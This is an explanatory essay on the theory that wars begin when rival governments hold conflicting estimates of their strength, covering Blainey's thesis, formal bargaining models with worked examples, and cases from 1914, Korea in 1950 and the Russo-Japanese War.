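# Mutual optimism as a cause of war and transparency as its remedy

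## What does it mean to say that wars begin when both sides expect to win?

In the study of international relations, mutual optimism explains war as the result of two governments disagreeing about how a war between them would go. Each expects to do well by fighting, so neither will offer the terms that the other thinks it could get by force. The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey gave the idea its best-known form in 1973, and political scientists have since worked it into a mathematical theory of bargaining. The idea has practical appeal because it implies that governments would fight fewer wars if they could see each other's strength clearly.

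The political scientists Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub use the talks at Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, in the summer of 1990 as an example. Delegations from Iraq and Kuwait met there to settle a quarrel over oil, debt and territory. The talks failed, and Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August. Iraq's army was far larger than Kuwait's, which neither government had much reason to dispute, but they disagreed about what the United States would do. Iraq's leaders thought Washington would stay out, while Kuwait's leaders counted on its support. So Iraq expected to take much more by force than Kuwait would give up in talks, and Kuwait saw little reason to give way. "Expecting to win" describes this only loosely, since Kuwait expected a confrontation to turn out better for it than Iraq's terms but did not expect to beat Iraq alone.

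### Blainey's thesis

In the late 1960s, when Blainey was a professor of economic history at the University of Melbourne, a student leader urged him to lecture on the causes of war. He agreed on condition that the class could discuss every war except the one in Vietnam, as Paul Monk recounts in *Blainey's 'quiet classic' on war and peace* (*Rationale*, 2025). The lectures grew into a book on the wars of the previous three centuries, now in its fourth edition.

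In *The Causes of War* (1973), Blainey compares diplomats to merchants who trade in borders, spheres of influence and commercial privileges. What a government would accept for a concession, and what it would offer for one, depend on its estimate of its own bargaining power. When two governments' estimates conflict, each asks for more than the other will yield. The talks break down, and the same conflicting estimates make war look attractive to both. Blainey therefore criticizes historians who write that a breakdown of diplomacy "led to" a war, which he thinks explains about as much as saying that the end of winter led to spring.

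Blainey extends the comparison with money. A country with an overvalued currency learns of the problem from its trade statistics and has to act, however unpleasant the remedy. A country that overvalues its power has no such figures, and it can go on conceding too little for years unless its rival insists on war. His example is the eighteenth-century kingdom weakened by a new ruler's accession or by civil unrest. Its government kept bargaining as if nothing had changed, while its neighbours saw a much weaker state.

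The second half of the thesis explains how wars end. "War is a dispute about the measurement of power," Blainey writes, and fighting is the one convincing way to measure it. Once the battles have shown which side is stronger, the two governments can negotiate because they agree about their relative position, even if they disagree about the exact margin. Blainey cites the German sociologist Georg Simmel, who argued in 1904 that exact knowledge of the two sides' comparative strength would be the best way to prevent a war, but that often only the war itself can provide it. The rest of the debate about information and peace is largely about whether fighting is often the only way to get that knowledge.

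Agreement about bargaining power also fades, and Blainey reckons that in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries it rarely lasted a generation. Memories of the last war faded, new leaders blamed the old ones for the defeat, and armies, economies and alliances changed, until the defeated country recovered its confidence. Disagreement matters more between countries that have dealings with each other. Prussia and Afghanistan probably had contradictory ideas of their own bargaining power in the nineteenth century, but this had no consequences because they had almost no dealings with each other. Prussia and France were neighbours, and in 1870 each went to war fairly confident of beating the other.

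Blainey therefore argues that a clear preponderance of power on one side tends to promote peace, contrary to the older belief that an even balance does, because evenly matched rivals have little hope of an easy victory. In his survey of European wars, indecisive outcomes were soon followed by new wars. The War of the Polish Succession settled little, and the War of the Austrian Succession followed within five years. The peace of 1748 mostly restored the prewar position, and the next general war came eight years later. The French Revolutionary Wars left France dominant on land and Britain at sea, without showing which was stronger, and the Peace of Amiens of 1802 lasted little more than a year. By contrast, the wars that ended in 1815, 1871, 1918 and 1945 had decisive outcomes, and in Blainey's view long or unusually firm periods of peace followed.

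The survey is suggestive, but its use of the word "decisive" is a weakness. Blainey counts 1918 among the most decisive endings. Geoffrey Lehmann, reviewing the 2025 edition in *The Paradoxes of War*, calls Germany's defeat in that war indecisive and cites the Second World War, two decades later, as support for Blainey's general rule. If a reader can judge how decisive a war was by how long the peace lasted, the rule cannot be proved wrong. Blainey's own account of the interwar years is more careful. Germany was weak in the 1920s and France could get its way. Then Germany rearmed, and its estimate of its own strength came to contradict the French and British estimates. On this account, peace depends on what leaders believe about the distribution of power, and preponderance keeps the peace only while both sides recognise it.

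### The bargaining range

Blainey's merchants lose little when a sale falls through, but a war destroys lives and property on both sides, so two governments that are about to fight have a strong reason to look for some other settlement first. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), lists disagreement about relative power as one of five arguments for why rational governments might fight anyway. In his lecture notes *National Security Strategy* (2014), Branislav Slantchev of the University of California, San Diego, gives the simplest version of the bargaining model.

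Two states, A and B, dispute a territory whose whole value is 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p and takes everything; otherwise B does. War costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, both in the same units as the territory. A state with more resolve, one that cares more about the prize relative to the losses, has a smaller cost in these units. War is then worth the following to each side:

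A: p − cA

B: 1 − p − cB

A will accept any peaceful share of at least p − cA. B will accept any division that leaves it at least 1 − p − cB, so A can have up to p + cB. The bargaining range runs from p − cA to p + cB, and both sides prefer every division inside it to fighting. Its width is cA + cB, which is what the two sides together save by not fighting. If A would win half the time and each side's cost is 0.05, both sides prefer any division that gives A between 0.45 and 0.55 to war.

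Because war always costs something, the two values of war add up to 1 − (cA + cB), which is less than 1, so there is always a range of deals that both sides prefer to war. This is true whatever the present border is. If the border gives B less than war would, B is dissatisfied and threatens to fight, but A prefers moving the border into the range to fighting. At most one side can be dissatisfied at a time. The range exists even when the outcome is certain. If A is sure to win, B would give up everything to avoid the war, but A might still leave B a little, since conquest would cost A cA. Slantchev concludes that explaining war requires identifying what keeps the two sides from finding or trusting a deal inside the range. One obstacle is a commitment problem, such as a rising state's inability to bind itself to keep today's bargain tomorrow. Mutual optimism is a different obstacle, because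 it concerns where each side thinks the range lies.

### When no deal exists

So far both states know p. Suppose instead that there are two possible worlds. In one of them A is strong and wins with probability pH; in the other A is weak and wins with the lower probability pL. A thinks the probability that it lives in the world that favours it is qA. B gives that same world the probability qB. The values they expect from war become:

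A: pL + qA(pH − pL) − cA

B: 1 − pL − qB(pH − pL) − cB

These expectations are also each side's minimum terms, as Slantchev stresses again, with Ahmer Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011). If the two minimum terms add up to more than 1, no division can satisfy both. Adding the two lines and simplifying gives the condition for mutual optimism:

(qA − qB) × (pH − pL) > cA + cB

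The gap between the two sides' beliefs, multiplied by the difference in A's chances of winning between the two worlds, must exceed the total cost of war.

Suppose A wins with probability 0.7 in the world that favours it and 0.3 in the other. A gives the favourable world a probability of 0.8, while B gives it only 0.3. War costs each side 0.05. A puts its chance of winning at 0.62 and expects 0.57 after costs, while B puts its own chance at 0.58 and expects 0.53. These expectations add up to 1.10, more than the whole territory. A will not take less than 0.57 of it and B will not let A have more than 0.47, so no division is acceptable to both. The condition is met because the gap between their beliefs (0.5) times the gap between A's chances in the two worlds (0.4) is 0.20, twice the total cost of 0.10.

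If the cost rises to 0.15 each and beliefs stay the same, A expects 0.47 and B expects 0.43, for a total of 0.90. Any division that gives A between 0.47 and 0.57 is then acceptable to both, although they disagree about their strength as much as before. The table adds two cases in which costs stay low and B's belief changes.

| A's belief that the world favours A | B's belief that the world favours A | Cost to each side | A expects | B expects | Sum | Shares for A that both accept |
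|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 1.10 | none |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.47 to 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.57 to 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.57 to 0.63 |

The last two rows illustrate Blainey's account of peace with numbers. A is no less confident than before, but B has come to share most of A's view, perhaps after losing some battles, and that is enough to make a deal possible again. In Slantchev's account of war, chance decides single engagements, but the stronger side does better on average. Both governments can see this, and their disagreement shrinks until they can agree on a bargain. Their beliefs only need to come close enough that the remaining gap matters less than the cost of further fighting.

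Both sides can expect to win and still have a deal available. If each gives itself a 55 per cent chance and war costs each of them 0.1, their expectations after costs add up to 0.90, which is less than 1. Mutual optimism can also exist when one side expects to lose. If A puts its chance at 0.7, B puts its own at 0.45, and each has costs of 0.05, the sum is 1.05. This fits a looser version of Blainey's finding, given in the bookseller Harry Hartog's description of the 2025 edition of *The Causes of War*, that in some wars one nation expected to win and its rival at least expected to avoid defeat.

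Mutual optimism also differs from false optimism, which is a side's overestimate of its own chances. In the first row of the table, exactly one side is falsely optimistic, whichever world is real. If the world favours A, then A's true chance is 0.7 and its estimate of 0.62 was too low, while B estimated 0.58 when its true chance was 0.3. If the world favours B, A is the one that overestimated. So one badly mistaken government is enough to make peace impossible, and the other may have been cautious. This claim is weaker than Blainey's, which Lehmann quotes, that "most nations entered wars with an unjustified degree of optimism", and easier to defend.

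Mutual optimism depends as much on how far the two possible worlds differ as on what each side believes. When the worlds differ greatly, a modest disagreement is enough to produce it. Slantchev's example is an untested technology that might give one side a decisive advantage in battle. But if a side's chance of winning is 0.7 in one world and 0.3 in the other, no beliefs can produce mutual optimism once the total cost of war reaches 0.40. Slantchev grants that this makes very destructive wars hard to explain. Part of the explanation is that the condition uses the costs governments expect beforehand. Blainey holds that no war is accidental but that a war's length and bloodiness often are unintended. Lehmann recalls Blainey's example of Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker who predicted in the 1890s that an industrial war would be long and murderous and that soldiers would fight it from trenches. The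 policymakers of 1914 ignored him. Optimism about the cost of a war can close the bargaining range just as optimism about victory can.

The condition does not cover every war that starts from uncertainty. A government unsure of its rival's strength may knowingly risk war by offering too little, even when a deal is possible. The condition also leaves open how two governments come to hold such beliefs. Slantchev's notes take qA and qB as given, and theorists who ask whether two rational sides could form such beliefs have proposed competing definitions of mutual optimism.

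### Where the optimism comes from

Suppose A assigns the favourable world a probability of 0.8 and B assigns it 0.3 because A has developed and tested a new missile. These two probabilities could have arisen in three ways, and the remedy depends on which one occurred.

If B does not know about the test, the gap between their expectations rests on private information, facts that one side has and the other lacks, and it would close if B saw what A saw. Transparency suits this case, whether through disclosure, inspection or satellites. A's word alone would not convince B, because a weak state would make the same boast to get better terms. A may even prefer B to stay ignorant, if B could use the information to prepare against the missile.

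A government may also have evidence of its rival's strength and discount it. Slantchev lists many reasons why governments overrate themselves, including religious or national feeling, contempt for the enemy, faith in their own weapons, and propaganda that they come to believe themselves. Another is that generals who want a war, or who want to avoid blame, may give politicians a flattering picture. The British prime minister H. H. Asquith complained that the War Office kept one set of figures to mislead the public, another to mislead the cabinet and a third to mislead itself. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera has argued that false optimism preceded the major wars of modern times. When bias is the problem, more data about the rival may do little good, because the government misjudges the data it already has. A leader in that position needs independent assessments and advisers who can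 safely bring bad news.

In the remaining case, B has studied the test carefully, and its officers honestly think the missile will matter less than A supposes. One army may believe in the offensive while the other trusts a new defensive tactic, and both beliefs can be reasonable until a war tests them. Formal theorists describe this as a difference in priors, the beliefs each side holds before the evidence comes in. Smith and Stam (2006) defend a model in which two nations start with different beliefs about which of them would eventually win, against critics who think it unnecessary to depart from a common prior. If Smith and Stam are right, two governments could open every arsenal to each other and still disagree. Evidence that bears on the doctrines themselves, such as the course of someone else's war fought with similar weapons, might bring their views closer. Without it, they face the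 problem Simmel described, that only fighting can show them which side is stronger.

Actual disputes mix these sources. In 416 BC Athens landed an army on the small island of Melos and demanded that it submit. In Thucydides' account, the Melians answered that they knew as well as the Athenians how heavy the odds were, but trusted in the gods and in help from Sparta. Athens had no hidden force to reveal, so disclosure could not have helped. The Melians refused, no help came, and the Athenians killed the men and enslaved the women and children. At the Jeddah talks, the decisive fact was what the United States would do, and the United States was not there. Iraq and Kuwait could have shown each other every tank they owned without learning it.

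## Why can't rivals settle their disagreement about strength without fighting?

When the two governments do hold the decisive facts, they could share and compare them. The central question of Fearon's 1995 article is why they so often fail to, when they could have reached the same outcome without the losses of a war.

If two rational governments both expect to win a war, each has reason to doubt its own estimate. There is only one true probability that A would beat B, so at least one government probably lacks some fact that the other holds. If they pooled what they knew, they would arrive at the same estimate, and the costs of war would again leave room for a deal. (Fearon treats a disagreement that persists after full disclosure as a departure from strict rationality, a view Smith and Stam dispute.) A full explanation of a war therefore has to include both the missing information and what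 kept the two governments from sharing it when both stood to gain.

Fearon argues that rivals can't settle the disagreement because each has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. This information includes such things as war plans, allies' intentions and a people's willingness to bear a long war. Each government wants to avoid the losses of war, but it also wants good terms, and it bargains over who gets what in the same talks where it might share this information.

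### Offering less in the hope that the rival is weak

In the model Slantchev and Tarar use, one government, the proposer, makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to a dissatisfied rival, which either accepts or goes to war. The rival is one of two types, meaning versions of a state that its opponent cannot tell apart. A strong rival would win a war with probability 0.75 and a weak one with probability 0.25. The whole prize is worth 1, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The rival knows its own type, but the proposer can only estimate it.

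A strong rival expects 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65 from war, so it accepts any offer of at least 0.65. A weak rival expects 0.15, so it accepts any offer of at least 0.15. Only these two offers make sense for the proposer, because a strong rival would reject anything in between and a weak rival would have accepted less.

Offering 0.65 is safe. Both types accept, and the proposer keeps 0.35. Offering 0.15 is a gamble. If the rival is weak, it accepts and the proposer keeps 0.85. If the rival is strong, it fights, and the proposer gets its own value for that war, 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15. Writing q for the proposer's estimate of the chance that the rival is strong, the gamble is worth

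0.85(1 − q) + 0.15q = 0.85 − 0.70q

This is more than the safe 0.35 whenever q is below 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71.

| Proposer's estimate that the rival is strong | Expected value of offering 0.15 | Value of offering 0.65 | Better offer | Chance of war, on the proposer's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 70% |
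| 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.65 | none |

In this risk-return trade-off, the proposer accepts some danger of war for the chance of a better bargain. In the third row, it does so even though it believes that its rival is probably strong and that war will probably follow. The proposer could secure peace by making the safe offer, but it declines because that offer would give a weak rival 0.50 more than necessary.

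In general, the proposer gambles when q is below d/(d + c), where d is the difference between the two winning chances and c is the total cost of war. Raising each side's cost to 0.2 lowers this threshold from 0.71 to 0.56, so higher costs make the proposer more cautious but don't rule out the gamble. Theorists disagree about whether a war that starts this way counts as a case of mutual optimism.

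If the gamble fails, the proposer bears the whole loss, because only the proposer makes offers. A strong rival gets 0.65 from war, the same as it would have got from the safe offer, while the proposer gets 0.15 instead of 0.35. Slantchev and Tarar acknowledge an earlier finding by Leventoğlu and Tarar that when both sides have some bargaining power, rational play can also lead to outcomes in which nobody gambles. So private information can lead to war in this way, but it does not have to.

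Two governments can agree about their relative strength and still fight. In Fearon's version of the model, the first state does not know its rival's resolve. Suppose both sides know that each would win half the time and that war would cost the proposer 0.1. The rival's cost is either 0.05, because it cares a great deal about the territory, or 0.35, because it does not. A resolute rival accepts no less than 0.45, while an irresolute one settles for 0.15. Offering 0.45 avoids war and leaves the proposer with 0.55. Offering 0.15 leaves it with 0.85 if the rival is irresolute, but leads to a war worth 0.4 if the rival is resolute. The proposer therefore makes the lower offer if it puts the chance of a resolute rival below two-thirds. For this reason, Fearon rejects Blainey's claim that wars require a disagreement about relative power. Historians often describe wars as the result of misjudged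 resolve, for example when they write that North Korea misjudged American willingness to defend the South in 1950.

Even when all of these conditions hold, war is only a possibility. In the example, it happens if the rival turns out to be strong, which the proposer could not have known. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), the political scientist Erik Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why one dispute became a war and another did not is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If he is right, private information can help explain how often wars happen but is a poor guide to which crisis will lead to one.

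### Why the rival's word is not enough

The rival in the example cannot settle the matter by saying that it is strong, since a weak rival would say the same to get 0.65 instead of 0.15. Fearon proves this more generally, using a model in which the second state can make any statement about its interests before the first state makes its demand. If the second state loses nothing by making the statement, the first state makes the same demand whatever it hears (unless it picks its demands at random), and the risk of war does not change. He allows an exception for states that expect to meet in similar disputes often enough to make a reputation for honesty worth protecting.

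Governments reasoned this way in the crisis of July 1914. On 18 July the German secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, cabled his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate but had little effect, because German leaders knew that Russia would have said the same thing if it meant to back down. By 26 July the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, feared that France and Britain would support Russia because they took Germany's own warnings for a bluff.

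Germany could also have asked Britain directly what it would do. Bethmann avoided pointed questions because they might have exposed how strongly Germany supported Austria's plans, and he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor to the British public or to the Social Democrats at home. Fearon suggests that the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, may therefore have seen no need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it was already hard for Austria and Germany to back down.

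Governments also have a reason to hide their strength, because revealing it can help an opponent prepare. In early 1904 Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan was better informed, because its intelligence service understood Russian weaknesses in north-east Asia well and its leaders knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved an army that few outsiders had seen fight. Japan had offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria throughout 1903, but the Russians, confident of their position, conceded little. Telling them how good the Japanese army was would not have helped, since they had no reason to believe it. Explaining how Japan planned to win would have been more persuasive, but it would also have let Russia prepare. Fearon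 admitted in 1995 that nobody had yet worked out the theory of this second motive for silence.

Slantchev has since done so, and his main case is the Chinese intervention in Korea in 1950. After the North Korean army collapsed, American leaders wanted to unify the peninsula without fighting China. Chinese officials hinted that they might intervene, but Washington discounted the hints and looked for evidence that a bluffing government would not produce. Aircraft searched for troop movements, agents watched Beijing for preparations against air raids, and allies with contacts in China passed on their estimates. None of these sources found such evidence, and American forces advanced north.

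More than 300,000 Chinese soldiers were on their way to Korea by roundabout routes, marching only at night. Slantchev thinks that showing them would have deterred the Americans. But the Chinese could not be sure of that, and they had no air cover. If the United States had responded by bombing the exposed columns, China would have lost the army without preventing the war. So it kept the advantage of surprise and accepted that war was almost certain. The Americans reasoned that a government serious about fighting would show some sign of it. This was sensible but wrong, because it overlooked the possibility that a strong opponent might want to look weak.

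### Signals that carry a risk of war

To convince a rival that it is strong or resolved, a government has to do something that a weak or irresolute one would not. Fearon lists five common forms of costly signal: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public commitments that would hurt a leader at home if he broke them. Mobilisation works because it ties a government's reputation to the dispute and makes war more likely. A government that is ready to fight fears that risk less than a bluffing one does, so the rival can learn something from its willingness to take the risk.

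A government's attempt to correct its rival's optimism can itself bring on a war, because the steps that show it is serious also make it harder to back down. When two very optimistic governments each think the other expects too much from fighting, both take such steps, and they can commit themselves to war before either has persuaded the other. Fearon argues that leaders in 1914 thought whoever struck first would gain a large advantage, which narrowed the range of deals they could trust, so relatively few signals were enough to commit Russia on one side and Germany and Austria on the other. Optimism can also make a signal too weak. Slantchev and Tarar note that when military preparation is expensive, a government that thinks its rival is weak may prepare too little to deter a strong one.

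In the extreme case, a state goes to war to send a signal. Fearon suggests that a rising state may seek a war to show that it has become stronger than others realise, and that an apparently declining state may fight to show that it is not declining. A small nation may also fight a war it expects to lose, as Finland did against the Soviet Union, to deter others from trying to subjugate it.

Costly messages can also reassure. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) models two groups whose members meet generation after generation and decide each time whether to attack. Some groups are "bad" and always attack. A normal group gets 1 if both hold back, a smaller amount g if it attacks an opponent who holds back, 0 if both attack, and a loss of ℓ if it holds back and the other attacks. It therefore holds back only if it thinks the other will hold back with a probability of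 at least ℓ/(1 + ℓ − g), which is two-thirds when g is 0.5 and ℓ is 1. Before they act, the older member of one group can send a costly private message of reassurance to the younger member of the other.

Whether the message works depends on how much the sender must sacrifice to send it. If the sacrifice is too small, bad groups send the message too, and the receiver learns nothing from it. If it is too large, nobody sends the message. Over a middle range, normal groups sometimes send it after an earlier meeting that seemed hostile, and bad groups copy them just often enough to leave the receiver barely persuaded. Fewer conflicts then begin between two normal groups. The messages don't shorten such conflicts once they begin, however, because in the model a conflict between normal groups ends only when someone mistakes hostility for restraint.

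Gyarmathy and Lukyanov then add a small chance that the exchange leaks. A leaked success can lead later generations to permanent peace, while a leaked failure can lead to permanent distrust or make conflicts last longer. They conclude that private channels are safer unless the public on both sides can rally round a single visible success. Their messages are about hostile intentions, so the model applies only indirectly to disputes about strength. But their advice has some archival support. They cite Katagiri and Min's study of documents from the Berlin Crisis, which found that officials often thought private statements more credible than public ones. This finding is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Fearon's result, since leaders usually face smaller penalties for breaking private statements.

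### What the fighting teaches

The political scientist Eric Min points out in *Painful Words* that most wars between states over the last two centuries have ended in a negotiated settlement. Both sides could usually have kept fighting. Like Blainey, bargaining theorists mostly explain these settlements by what the two sides learned about their strength from the fighting.

*The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev 2003) models a war as a series of battles over a fixed number of military objectives. The two sides take turns making offers. Whenever one refuses, they fight a battle, and the winner moves one objective closer to total victory. One side does not know whether its opponent is weak, moderately strong or very strong. It can learn from battle results, which neither side can fake but which depend partly on luck. It can also learn from the opponent's offers and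 refusals, which are easier to interpret but which the opponent chooses strategically.

Battles give the proposer in the first example evidence about the rival's strength. Suppose that a strong rival wins six battles in ten and a weak one four in ten, and that the proposer at first thinks the two equally likely. Each defeat multiplies the odds that the rival is strong by 1.5, so the proposer puts the chance of a strong rival at 0.60 after one defeat, 0.69 after two and 0.77 after three, which is past the 0.71 at which the generous offer becomes the better one. A victory would cancel one defeat, and a run of luck could mislead the proposer for some time. The calculation leaves out the ground the proposer loses with each defeat. Slantchev's model includes it, so the terms of a settlement there depend on the military position as well as on what the sides have learned.

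Refusing an offer can reveal more about a rival's strength than a battle does. In the single-offer example, only a strong rival would turn down 0.15, so a refusal would show that the rival is strong. When further offers will follow, a weak rival may also refuse in the hope of a better one, so a refusal is weaker evidence. Even so, Slantchev finds that in his model offers and refusals carry more information than battles do. The two can conflict, as when an opponent that is losing battles keeps making extravagant demands, and the uninformed side then has to weigh the demands against the losses.

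Slantchev draws two conclusions that bear on Blainey's argument. A war can stop once both sides agree on how likely the various outcomes are, well before either expects to lose. A government can also start a war without expecting to win. If a strong state slightly overestimates a weak opponent, the opponent can profit from a short war and an early settlement. Because wars can begin this way, Slantchev considers the old puzzle of how both sides could expect to win less important.

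### Talking during wars

In models of this kind, belligerents exchange offers throughout a war and settle once their estimates are close enough. Min tested the connection between battles and talks for his book *Words of War* (2025). According to UCLA, where he teaches, his data cover more than 1,700 battles and 189 periods of negotiation in 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Only about a quarter of those negotiations ended the fighting.

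The Russo-Japanese War fits the theory well. Japan won battle after battle from 1904, yet Tsar Nicholas II held out for victory until the spring of 1905, when his army lost at Mukden, where combined casualties exceeded 150,000, and his fleet lost at Tsushima. The two governments began their only talks 95 per cent of the way through the war and signed a treaty within a month. In the Falklands War of 1982, by contrast, mediators had Britain and Argentina exchanging proposals within days of the invasion. The first two rounds of talks took up more than half of the war and achieved nothing, and a one-day third round formalized the British victory.

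To see which pattern is typical, Min sorted every day of every war into days with talks, days without them and the day the war ended. He then estimated how one side's success over the previous sixty days changed the chance of moving from one category to another. In wars before 1945, lopsided fighting made talks more likely to start and, once they had started, more likely to succeed. After 1945 it no longer predicted when talks would start, though it still predicted whether they would succeed. Talks also took place on 28 per cent of war-days, up from 11 per cent before. Min attributes the change to international organisations and third governments, which since the Second World War have been able to push belligerents into talks whether or not they want a deal. Talks started by third parties were much less likely to end a war than those the belligerents started themselves.

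Two wars between similar opponents differed in when the sides negotiated. In 1897, Greece and the Ottoman Empire did not negotiate until the Ottoman army had clearly won. When Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, outsiders kept the parties talking almost constantly, but the talks mostly failed until Turkey had gained a lot of territory.

Min's results support the idea that fighting makes deals possible. They also count against "ripeness" theory, a leading account of conflict resolution, which predicts that belligerents will negotiate seriously when they reach a painful stalemate. Clear trends in the fighting predicted talks better than stagnation did. But the results are weaker evidence of learning than they seem, because a run of defeats destroys soldiers and loses ground as well as possibly persuading a government that it was wrong about its strength, and either effect could lead to a settlement.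 Dividing the wars at 1945 raises a similar problem, because nuclear weapons appeared in the same year as the United Nations. Min controls for whether a belligerent had nuclear weapons, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

His data fit least well with the assumption that governments make offers constantly and lose nothing by doing so. Before 1945 governments rarely negotiated while fighting, so they had few refusals to learn from. Slantchev had suggested that governments may prefer to put off talks until an armistice if a willingness to talk reveals so much. A newer model, in Ramos-Mercado's *Reasons for Peace*, matches the long silences better. In it, the weaker side either concedes at the outset or enters a contest of endurance, which continues until a rare piece of battlefield news arrives. Then one side gives in at once or the contest starts again.

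Belligerents can also use talks to help their war effort, with no intention of settling. Min's *Words of War* collects cases in which they negotiated to rest their troops, bring up reinforcements or satisfy outsiders. Margaret Thatcher declined to negotiate during the Falklands War because she thought Argentina would draw the talks out until Britain could no longer use force. In October 2022 Ukraine turned down a Russian call for talks and a ceasefire, suspecting that Russia wanted time to conscript soldiers and prepare an offensive. Russian sources later confirmed that this had been the plan.

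## Can two rational sides both be optimistic on the eve of war?

Fearon's argument that two confident governments should each doubt their own estimates is a problem for Blainey's thesis. Even if governments can't exchange secrets, each can learn from the other's willingness to fight, because a rival that knows its own army and still wants war may have a better army than outsiders thought. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay, in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), argued that rational governments would learn so much from each other's willingness that mutual optimism could never lead them to war. Slantchev and Tarar published a reply in 2011, and Fey and Ramsay have kept answering it in drafts since.

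### A bet that unravels

Fey and Ramsay begin with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. They then announce simultaneously whether they want to play. If both agree, the player with the higher number gains 1 and the other loses 1, or both get 0 if they tie. Each player also pays a cost of less than 1/6 for playing. If either declines, both get 0.

Suppose Alice has rolled a 4 and thinks only about her own die. She beats three of Bob's six possible numbers and loses to two, so she expects to gain 1/6 before the cost, and the game looks worth playing. With a 3 she would lose more often than she won. A player who reasons this way agrees to play with a 4, 5 or 6, and when both players have rolled one of these numbers, both expect a profit.

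But Bob reasons the same way, so he agrees only if he holds at least a 4. Alice can then do no better than tie with a 4, so she should decline, and so should Bob with a 4. If both now play only on a 5 or 6, a 5 can't win either. If they play only on a 6, every game is a tie that costs both players money, so nobody plays, whatever they rolled.

In a dispute between states, each government may have a secret report on the quality of its troops or the reliability of its allies. A favorable report makes war look attractive until the government considers how favorable its rival's report must be for the rival to want war too.

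### From dice to war

In Fey and Ramsay's general model, each government chooses whether to stand firm or negotiate, and war happens only if both stand firm. If either chooses to negotiate, they get a settlement. Its terms can depend on the true balance of power, including facts that neither government fully knows, but not on who asked for talks or what threats came first. War costs both sides something, and when it comes, both know it. The two governments have different information but share a common prior, so they would agree if they knew the same things. Under these conditions, no equilibrium contains a war. (In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing its strategy while the other keeps to its own.)

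If the two strategies lead to war in some set of circumstances, then in each of them A prefers war to the settlement given what it knows, because otherwise it would negotiate. A therefore also prefers war on average across all of them, and the same is true of B. So, averaged over these circumstances, each side's chance of winning exceeds its share of the settlement by at least its cost of war. The two chances add up to 1, and so do the two shares, so 1 would have to be at least as large as 1 plus the two costs of war. That is impossible, so there are no such circumstances. The common prior matters because it makes both governments weight the circumstances identically. Without it, their average chances of winning need not add up to 1.

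Fey and Ramsay let either side have peace by asking for it because they wanted a setting without commitment problems or other competing causes of war. They don't suppose that every crisis works this way. In their setting, war can happen only when both sides want it, and mutual optimism should then be enough to produce it.

Fey and Ramsay's result builds on a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann published in 1976. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann proved that if two people have a common prior, and their current estimates of some probability are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. Economists used similar reasoning to show that two traders cannot both expect to profit from swapping a risky asset when it is common knowledge that both expect to. Fey and Ramsay assume less than Aumann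 did, because their governments need to know only that they are about to fight, not what the other's estimate is.

Real leaders are less careful than this, and Fey and Ramsay ask how careless they can be before the result fails. An intelligence service might always report when the rival is weak and stay silent when the rival is strong. A careful leader would take silence as a sign of strength, while an inattentive leader would learn from the reports but not from silence. The theorem still holds for two inattentive leaders, because a leader who hears nothing uses an average of the good and bad cases, and the sums in the proof work with such averages.

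Fey and Ramsay's argument against mutual optimism as a cause of war still holds when leaders are biased toward good news, so that bias alone does not rescue Blainey's argument. Fey and Ramsay's argument fails when leaders make worse mistakes, such as ruling out the truth altogether. It can also fail when leaders' ideas of what is possible overlap in inconsistent ways. One of Fey and Ramsay's examples of faulty reasoning is a person who can place the truth to within one step on a five-step scale but never works out what that ability implies.

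### Who can keep the peace?

Slantchev and Tarar argue that the peace in this model has little to do with what governments infer from each other's behaviour. They test this by removing the uncertainty. Suppose each side would win half the time and war would cost each of them 1/4, so that war is worth 1/4 to both. The settlement gives A 4/5 and B 1/5, so B would rather fight. But if B stands firm, A chooses to negotiate, and B has to accept the settlement. The model therefore produces peace without any optimism or uncertainty, on terms that B finds worse than war.

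Slantchev and Tarar also question Fey and Ramsay's explanation of their theorem, which was that if two governments about to fight have a hot line, at least one will always want to call with a proposal that the other accepts. They build a game in which the side satisfied with the present border can reopen talks after any refusal. Every equilibrium is peaceful, and the border never moves. The satisfied state has no reason to offer anything, because it can always prevent the war by calling again, while its rival is left permanently with less than it expects from fighting. Slantchev and Tarar think this result is silly, and they conclude that a sensible model needs a point at which refusing an offer means war. Otherwise a dissatisfied state cannot put pressure on its rival, and the rival learns nothing from its refusals.

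This criticism seems right about real crises. Kuwait could not have stopped the invasion of August 1990 by asking for another round of talks. To keep the peace, a government facing a rival that wants war has to offer concessions the rival will accept.

Fey and Ramsay had a separate reason for setting aside the take-it-or-leave-it model of the last section. A refusal shows the proposer that its rival is strong, and the proposer would then make the generous offer, but the rules of the game don't allow a second one. On this view, its optimism is gone by the time the fighting starts, and the war happens because the proposer can't change its offer.

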